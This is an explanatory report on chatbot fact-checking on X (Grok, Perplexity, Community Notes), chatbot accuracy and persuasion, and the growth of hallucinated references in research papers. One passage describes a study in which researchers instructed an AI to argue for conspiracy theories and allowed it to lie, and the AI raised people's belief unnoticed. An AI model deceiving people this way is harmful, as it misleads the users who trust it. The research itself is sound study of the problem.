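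A chatbot can also supply personal attacks. In *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans to argue on a small forum about whether Messi or Ronaldo was the better player. Participants could consult ChatGPT but no other source. They asked it for aggressive replies, and their posts grew more alike and contained personal attacks and straw men. The study had no group arguing without ChatGPT, so the fans might have insulted each other anyway. But when a third person joined a debate between two others, participants used ChatGPT less so that they could communicate better, apparently because they felt it got in the way.

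A user may tag Grok both to humiliate an opponent and to avoid the insults that would follow. None of these studies of X asked users why they had tagged Grok, so they cannot show which motive is more common.

### Has Grok replaced Community Notes?

X already had a public system for correcting posts called Community Notes, where users write notes that appear once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that only about 10 percent of notes ever appear. Someone who wants a correction quickly therefore has good reason to ask Grok instead of writing a note.

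A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator described in early 2026, links Grok's launch to a decline in notes. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, there were fewer requests for notes, notes, ratings and contributors than projected. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, also noticed a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes, but do not claim to have shown that Grok caused the fall.

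Bobek and colleagues concluded instead that the two systems run largely in parallel. Of the 69,157 posts they examined that someone had asked Grok about, only 4.9 percent had received a note. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were not significantly more or less likely to draw a request for a note or to end up with a visible one.

Both findings could be right. Suppose volunteers who used to write ten notes a week now write five because Grok seems to be doing the job. Notes would become rarer on every kind of post, so comparing posts with many Grok requests to posts with few might not reveal the decline. Bobek and colleagues made that kind of comparison, using only data from after Grok's launch. Zhou and Hou's method can detect a general decline, but its estimate of Grok's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in the spring of 2025.

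Another possible cause is fatigue among the volunteers, most of whose notes never appear. Indicator reported signs of this fatigue and suggested that Grok could speed up a decline that had other causes. A convincing test would compare similar groups of users who gained access to Grok at different times.

By 2026, AI was also writing many of the notes. X began accepting notes from automated writers in July 2025, and Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains that human raters still decide which notes appear. An AI-written note has to satisfy people who usually disagree before the public sees it, while a Grok reply appears without that check.

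Grok is far quicker than Community Notes and covers many more posts. Wack and Warren found that its median reply took 59 seconds in early 2026. Of the 29,294 original posts in their main sample, 84.4 percent had no note at all and 3.3 percent had a visible one. Notes that became visible typically did so 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate. X does not display notes that do this, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on these posts.

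But a note reaches many more people than a Grok reply, because X shows it directly beneath the post. In the data from Mei and colleagues, the median post that started a thread had 39,304 views, while the median Grok reply had 20 after two days. Many people view a post before any note appears, but a note that reached even 1 percent of that audience would have almost 400 readers. If Grok discourages even a few volunteers from writing notes, its replies may not reach enough people to make up for the missing notes.

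### Do people believe a claim less when it comes from an AI?

Readers seem to find a claim somewhat less convincing when they are told it comes from an AI. Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025), in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, showed 1,029 people in Germany the same argument for the flu vaccine, varying only the named source. Participants rated its correctness at 4.13 out of 5 when it was attributed to the country's expert committee on vaccination, 3.83 when no source was named, and 3.59 when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Ratings of the argument's strength followed the same order, with smaller gaps.

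These effects were small, and they may be smaller still in an ordinary comment thread. Beckmann and colleagues left out 130 people who could not correctly identify the source afterwards, so the results apply to readers who had noticed the label. The participants were also older and better educated than most Germans, and about half had never used a tool such as ChatGPT. In earlier studies of automated journalism, readers in China and South Korea gave higher ratings to articles labelled as machine-written, while readers in the United States and the Netherlands gave them lower ones. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted a search answer only slightly less when they believed AI had written it.

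A writer still gains by leaving out the source. In the German experiment, participants rated the argument 0.24 points higher for correctness when it had no name on it than when it was attributed to ChatGPT. The person in the speed-limit thread who states that road deaths fell by a third, without naming a source, avoids this penalty.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested a label that named both the committee and ChatGPT. With this label, the argument scored 3.70 for correctness, well below its score under the committee's name alone and not significantly better than its score under ChatGPT's name alone. Readers gave the experts little credit for vouching for the text. If other audiences react the same way, a person who carefully checks an AI answer and then mentions the AI will gain little credibility from having checked.

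People who admit to using AI also risk their reputations. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of them, and that others do. A poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that participants judged such employees lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who had other help or none. In a hiring task, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that this penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use.

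In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. Engineers who believed the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average. This penalty was larger for women and older workers.

People's reactions also depend on what the AI was used for. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), who found that using AI for technical jobs such as writing code drew much less criticism than using it for social tasks. Everett explains that people see using AI for a social task as a sign that the person cares less. An argument with a stranger falls somewhere between the two. People who complain about "botsplaining", for example, object both that the pasted text may be wrong and that the sender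 hasn't bothered to write their own reply.

None of these reputation experiments tested public argument, and the millions of people who tag Grok do so openly. Bobek and colleagues suggest that people may avoid asking repeatedly because they fear for their reputations, but that is speculation. The penalty may also be weaker on X, because someone who tags Grok is not presenting its answer as their own work.

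### Answering "the AI says so"

If people regularly ask whoever cites Grok whether they checked its answer, they still expect AI answers to be verified. A different norm may be forming if people accept the answer without asking, or complain only when someone hasn't consulted Grok. Research on Grok has mostly counted requests to it, and those counts don't show which norm people follow.

It would be reasonable to ask for a source when someone cites Grok, since its answers often don't give one. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort Grok's answers and found that 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave no evidence. So a user who responds to "source?" by tagging Grok will usually get a verdict with no specific source. No study has counted how often the other side then objects.

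Some users question Grok about its sources. One user in the data from Migliarini and colleagues asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. After Grok cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the user asked whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that the agency had a strong record but had made communication mistakes during the pandemic. The user was right to question the source, but relied on the same chatbot for the answer.

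Others argue with Grok directly, as happened in 13.5 percent of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues studied. Grok often defended its answers, but sometimes apologised and changed its position after finding that it had made a mistake or used a source it considered biased. These arguments can expose errors, but they don't show whether anyone held the person who cited Grok responsible for checking its answers.

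Most Grok replies get no response. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that a Grok reply draws 37.5 percent fewer replies and 8.3 percent fewer likes than a human reply in the same thread. They conclude that Grok discourages discussion, but readers may stay silent because they consider the question settled, think the answer is worthless, or see no point in replying to a chatbot.

A user who dislikes Grok's verdict can also ask another chatbot. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. On posts that both chatbots had rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. These disagreements are common enough for a determined user to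 find something to quote. The division by party suggests that some people already have a preferred chatbot, but it doesn't show that they reject answers from the other one.

Two chatbots can agree and both be wrong. In 2025, X users disputed photographs that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that people cited answers from both Grok and ChatGPT that wrongly traced the pictures to the evacuation of Afghanistan. The fact-checker PolitiFact found that the photographs were real and that the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published them. By then the two answers had fuelled hours of argument, which someone could have settled much sooner by tracing the photographs to the newspaper.

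Asking Grok is a well-documented habit, but there is little evidence that it has become a norm. None of these studies shows people blaming someone for failing to ask it. The workplace research comes closer to showing a norm, because it found that people expect disapproval for using AI and that others do disapprove. But they disapprove whether or not the person checked the AI's output. Such a norm could lead people to cite AI answers openly less often without making anyone more careful about sources.

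The evidence about politicians comes from individual cases. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of artificial intelligence at Umeå University, responded that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson had described using a chatbot to think through his decisions, not citing one in a debate.

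A case that October involved an actual dispute, though not a chatbot's answer. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), someone had proposed a Community Note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong, and X never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. X had shown the draft only to certain users, so most people who opened MSNBC's post would have seen no note.

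## Are people better informed when AI does the fact-checking?

The case for letting AI check claims starts with the fact that most people do little checking themselves. A reader who doubts a post about road deaths can look up the city's figures, wait for a Community Note that will probably never appear, or scroll on. A chatbot can give an answer in about a minute, often for free, and it can help even if it is less accurate than a professional. Suppose a reader judges doubtful posts correctly 60 percent of the time and a chatbot does so 75 percent of the time, which is still too low for a newspaper's fact-checker. Adopting the chatbot's verdicts would reduce the reader's mistakes from 40 per hundred posts to 25.

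A chatbot will also confirm claims that people wrongly doubt. When users ask Grok about posts, it rates about as many true as false, whereas professional fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and mostly choose false ones. Wack and Warren found that across 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8 percent of verdicts were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and said yes to 73.7 percent of them. They also cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. If so, human fact-checkers do little to correct the more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

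Chatbots also compare well with what people used before. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to the six most popular chatbots in the United States. The chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. The comparison favored the search engines, because NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a user might have opened a false link on a page that passed. AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Every story in the test was false, however, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

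### How often are the verdicts right?

*@Grok Is This True?*, the largest study of AI fact-checking, covers both true and false claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. They then compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another 64.0 percent of the time.

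The chatbot's match rate of 54.5 percent should be compared with 64.0 percent, the rate at which two professional fact-checkers match each other, rather than with 100 percent. Fact-checkers who rate the same post often disagree. If a post combines an accurate figure with a misleading implication, for instance, one may call it true and another mixed, and no answer key shows which is right. A chatbot as good as a professional should therefore match a professional about as often as a second professional would.

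A small gap in agreement can go with a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose every post is either true or false, and two fact-checkers are each right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which is 68 percent of the time. A chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time would agree with each of them 56 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so it would be 12 points behind in agreement but 20 points behind in accuracy. A chatbot that never made a mistake would agree with each fact-checker 80 percent of the time, more often than they agree with each other. Real ratings have more than two grades and people often make the same mistakes, so this arithmetic can't convert the study's figures into accuracy rates.

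Grok's shortfall may also have been partly due to which version answered. When Renault and colleagues queried Grok models directly, through xAI's interface for programmers, the models agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. A revised version of the study, which Wack and Warren describe, used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

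The two bots also gave opposite verdicts on about one post in five, not counting posts on which they differed only mildly. Wack and Warren got a similar result in 2026 when they had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Among the posts the model could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. When two bots contradict each other on a true-or-false question, at least one is wrong, so between them they must make many mistakes.

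The more recent *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026) is much less encouraging. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating on its six-label scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models working from their training alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's rarely found relevant sources.

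These scores have no human benchmark like the one Renault and colleagues used. A second team of fact-checkers would also disagree with some of PolitiFact's labels, and some errors, such as answering "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", would hardly mislead anyone. When the researchers gave the models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Those summaries presumably included PolitiFact's findings on many of the test claims, so the models were good at finding and applying conclusions that people had already reached. This is useful, but it depends on people checking the claims first.

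### What do people believe afterwards?

Accurate fact-checks help only if people take them into account. Renault and colleagues tested whether people do so in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, and AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Grok always answers under its own name on X, so the result with its name disclosed is more realistic.

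An earlier experiment found no such benefit. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had 2,159 people judge 40 political headlines. Some saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw one by a human. The researchers measured *discernment*, or how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. If a reader rates true headlines 60 out of 100 for belief on average and false ones 40, discernment is 20 points. If a fact-checker makes the reader more sceptical of everything and lowers both averages by 10 points, discernment is still 20.

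ChatGPT correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, or their willingness to share true rather than false ones. Human fact-checks improved both. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its answer was "unsure". Perhaps readers took "unsure" as a weak sign that a headline was true, since ChatGPT labelled most false headlines false.

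*PNAS* published this experiment in December 2024, but it first appeared in August 2023, more than a year before OpenAI added search to ChatGPT. Grok and Perplexity both search the web, which may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, though the experiments also used different claims. Wrong verdicts are still a danger, because the more people trust a fact-checker, the more its mistakes mislead them.

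Readers' distrust of AI does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 participants, telling some that a human had produced a fact-check and others that AI had helped. The fact-checks improved discernment either way. This fits the small penalties for AI authorship in the studies of vaccine arguments and search answers. However, the experiments tested the effect of the label, not the quality of AI-written fact-checks.

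### Talking people out of false beliefs

Some of the most encouraging results come from conversations where an AI can respond to a person's own reasons. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them, and then had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A human could do the same, but few people have both the patience and the detailed factual knowledge.

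Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI fact-checking with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. The AI fact-checked the specific claims each participant made. This lowered their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation did, and more than simply telling them that the claim was wrong. Also tailoring the arguments to a person's values made no significant difference. The most convinced participants changed their minds the most, though their confidence also had the furthest to fall.

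The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others, and allowed it to lie. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the theory. Participants it had misled rated it as more informative than those it had set straight did, and said they trusted AI more afterwards.

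Some other findings were more reassuring. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and when it argued for the theory, a later correction could undo the damage. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory made these posts considerably more accurate, while those that promoted one had little effect. So whether a conversation informs or misleads people depends heavily on choices by the company that runs the model. Users can't see these choices and, judging by those ratings, won't detect them from the conversation.

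In these experiments, researchers recruited people and asked them to have the conversation. People on X who disagree with Grok can insult it, leave, or ask another chatbot, and nobody has shown that the exchanges there change minds as much.

### Breaking news

Chatbots are weakest at fact-checking in the first hours of a news story, when demand for fact-checks is often high and there is little reliable reporting to retrieve. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or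 Tehran in some replies, and cited text that wasn't in the video.

At first, 31 percent of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. After a Community Note appeared under the post, Grok began citing it within a minute or so. It cited the note 67 times to explain that the video was fake, but still sometimes called the footage real. Grok also misjudged another fake video, of collapsing buildings, while drawing on accurate reports from CNN and other outlets. The reports confirmed that missiles had hit Israel, and Grok treated them as evidence that the footage was authentic.

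Grok did better when the right answer was that nobody knew. A post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, and in more than 170 replies Grok consistently said that it couldn't verify this.

More recent tests have found the same weakness. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was preparing to debunk. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its article on the claim came out and six after. Of the 33, 27 concerned pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported similar problems in March 2026, when X had its busiest days ever after American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

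Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also chose claims because they were false or misleading and already spreading. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google tried them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, and Gemini could have found them. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images themselves, which is an important limitation because a model that never receives a picture can only guess from the words around it.

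Most requests for fact-checks may be easier than these. In Wack and Warren's data, only 5 percent of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8 percent were about a factual claim. But NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate above 28 percent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The later audit used only ten false claims, so NewsGuard's choice of claims could explain part of the change.

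Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises strongly against trusting Grok's verdict on a single fast-moving story or a picture from a war, but accepts that its assessments may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve with time. However, people usually ask early. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample that ended up with a visible Community Note, only 55 had one before the first request to Grok, so Grok had no visible note to cite when it was first asked about the other 913.

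### Chatbots as the default source

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, expects most of these errors to become rare. Lichtenberg (2026) reported his argument, made at a journalism conference in October 2026, in the *Fortune* article *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*. Narayanan said the view of chatbots as programs that only predict the next word is out of date, because they now also search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data. He described their remaining problems as "gradually getting solved" and suggested that his young children may never come across invented facts the way adults do now.

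If that happens, he thinks people will come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" for nearly all plain factual questions, such as who is running for office. He expects this to take about a decade and compares it to Wikipedia's shift from a distrusted website to an authority. Journalists would be left with contested questions and storytelling. He adds, "I'm not saying it's inevitable. I'm not saying it's a good thing."

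The forecast about accuracy is plausible for settled facts, and the best chatbots already answer most questions about the day's news correctly. But the comparison with Wikipedia leaves out that Wikipedia earned its reputation partly because its readers all see the same article and can correct it. The people who could correct a chatbot's answer may never see it.

Problems with Narayanan's own example emerged within weeks. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a *Washington Post* investigation of how chatbots answered questions about that autumn's American elections. The chatbots relied heavily on an obscure website run by one person and repeated some of its errors. The owner had no bad intentions, and the site just happened to be written in a form that language models could use easily. ChatGPT cited the site much less after the *Post* raised the matter, and Copilot did the same after the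 story was published, but Anthropic's citations of it increased.

In *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Narayanan also called the imbalance of power between AI companies and publishers the "real crisis", since publishers need the chatbots' audience more than an AI company needs any one publisher. He wants journalists to have a say in how the companies design their systems, and suggested a body like the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

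### When it helps to hand over the checking

Whether a chatbot is accurate enough depends on the question and on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone who would have believed a post about last year's road deaths without checking will probably be better informed after asking a chatbot that can search, but someone who would have opened the city's accident figures may be worse informed if they ask a chatbot instead. For a video posted an hour ago, a chatbot that answers "nobody has confirmed this yet" is more useful than one that gives a verdict.

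Agreement between fact-checkers is weaker evidence when they all depend on the same source. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80 percent of the time on true-or-false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time. If both copy their answer from the same web page, they always agree but are still right only 80 percent of the time. A reader who asks a second chatbot can't easily tell which case applies.

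Chatbots also depend on human checkers. Grok's answers about the airport video improved when it could cite a Community Note, and several of the models Full Fact tested corrected themselves by citing its articles. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If Grok has discouraged volunteers from writing notes, as some of the evidence suggests, its users are losing some of the work that made its answers better. Chatbot users would also lose such work if fact-checking organisations had to close because chatbots had taken too many of their readers.

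Finally, somebody has to notice when the answers are wrong, and people who ask a chatbot because they know little about a subject are badly placed to do so. On X, a reader could at least compare Grok's 312 replies about the airport and see that they contradicted each other. The errors about the American elections became known because reporters looked for them. Full Fact points out that no independent body systematically tests whether chatbots give the public accurate information, and is developing a benchmark to do so.

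## How many invented references have entered the research literature?

When someone repeats a correct AI answer, nobody else can tell whether they checked it. Failures to check are easier to find in research papers, because readers expect authors to have read what they cite and can look up whether a cited work exists. An *invented reference* cites a work that does not exist. It is also called a hallucinated reference if a language model produced it.

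Long before AI, authors cited papers they hadn't opened, as the copied misprints suggest, but those papers existed. If a published paper contains an invented reference, probably no author, reviewer or editor looked that reference up, since a search would usually have exposed it.

李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, which identify records in a large index of biomedical papers, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned matched nothing in public databases. The authors may well have read the papers they meant to cite, but they admitted that they hadn't checked the finished list.

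### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and found 95.1 percent of them. Many of the others were references to news articles or websites, or had titles the software had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic references, extracted the titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the work appeared there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

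A reference that fails all these searches may still be real. It may come from an obscure journal, for example, or have a garbled title. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase above that level as hallucinated. They didn't try to decide which individual references were invented.

Suppose an archive receives a million references a month. Before language models, researchers fail to match 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. In August 2025 they fail to match 14,000. If ordinary errors still account for 10,000, the other 4,000 are hallucinated, a rate of 0.4 percent, though nobody can say which of the 14,000 they are. The estimate depends on the baseline. If ordinary failures had risen to 1.1 percent, perhaps because databases were slow to add recent work, the excess would be 3,000.

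The actual estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

| Archive | Contents | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles in medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

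If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. SSRN had by far the highest rate, but almost two-thirds of August's total was in PubMed Central, whose articles come from peer-reviewed journals.

Zhao and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate. They compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and made-up authors counted as genuine. An invented title that several papers had copied could also have passed the Google Scholar test. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that papers cite but that lead to no real publication.

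Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. In 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected, the rate of hallucinated references reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults.

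The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This sample leaves out papers that never reached a journal in PubMed Central, so the figure doesn't count cases where an editor noticed an invented reference and rejected the paper for good.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

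Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) reported a much lower rate in *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers and identified 4,046 as invented, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive was 0.27 percent, or about one in 370.

Some of this gap comes from timing. Topaz and colleagues averaged over three years, starting in 2023, when invented references were still rare. By the last quarter of 2025, they were finding 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is one reference in 7,700, which is still about twenty times lower than the other estimate.

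Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which references each team could test. Topaz and colleagues tested only the 77 percent that carried a PubMed ID. They looked up each ID and compared the title on record with the title in the citing paper. They used software to filter out mismatches caused by formatting, then searched four databases for the remaining works. But a work that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID of its own, so an invented reference could enter the test only if it carried another paper's ID, either because a model had made up a number already in use or because software had attached the ID of the nearest match.

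A reader makes this point in a comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The reader thinks publishers or PubMed Central add most of the IDs, and that the audit probably excluded the most blatant fakes. If software attached a wrong ID to only one invented reference in twenty, that alone would explain the remaining gap.

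Topaz and colleagues describe the 28.5 million excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports. That may be true, but if one in a thousand pointed to an invented paper, there would be 28,500 invented references among them, seven times as many as the audit found.

The researchers tested how often their system was right when it called a reference invented. Three reviewers examined 500 entries and found a precision of 91 percent. The researchers did not measure recall, the share of all invented references that the system caught, so their total is better evidence of a minimum than of the true number.

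The evidence of a trend is stronger because it comes from the same method throughout. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The excluded references would explain this tenfold rise only if the way IDs were attached had also changed a great deal.

Both teams date the steepest growth from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, but that lag can't explain a similar delay on preprint servers, which usually post papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growth came when chatbots began to search the web and assemble reference lists. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing.

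But neither team can show how any particular reference came about, and some were probably part of a fraud. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes 11 papers that the same two core authors published in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. This pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, rather than researchers who forgot to check their references.

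Journalists at *Nature* used a method that didn't depend on PubMed IDs. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the company Grounded AI ran its software on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists then checked only the 100 most suspicious by hand, and 65 of them had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6 percent of the sample, seven times the share of papers in the *Lancet* audit for the same year. The *Nature* sample covered every subject, however, so some of the difference could come from fields outside medicine. If the same share held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected.

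Researchers in computing have found similar shares in their own conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language technology. Invented references appeared in 20 papers (0.28 percent) in 2024 and 275 (2.59 percent) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found them in 2.3 percent of the 2026 papers from a leading conference on teaching computer science.

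### From 17 percent to 0.14 percent

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, published a much higher figure. He reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. In November he withdrew the result. His corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, gives a rate of 0.14 percent, or 13 invented references among 9,012.

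The original software extracted references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, could then run into the text after it. The software looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the DOI as invented. It also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

İlter traced the 939 citations that the software had flagged and found that at least 652 referred to real works and none was invented. The software had missed all 13 references that he now considers invented. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

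İlter re-examined his work after a reader asked how the 17.0 percent related to the paper's own breakdown of errors. This time he took the reference lists from the authors' source files and did not treat a failed search as proof that a work didn't exist. He also reviewed 326 doubtful references, for which an AI assistant prepared the verdicts. Nobody else checked them, and for 280 he relied on the automated search results and general knowledge instead of a separate search. A few verdicts may be wrong, but not enough to bring the rate close to 17 percent.

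The corrected rate is about a third of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, and about ten times the *Lancet* audit's rate for late 2025. İlter gives a margin of error of 0.08 to 0.25 percent, which is probably too narrow because it treats the references as independent, although 11 of the 13 came from two papers. One more or one fewer such paper would noticeably change the rate.

### Chimeric references

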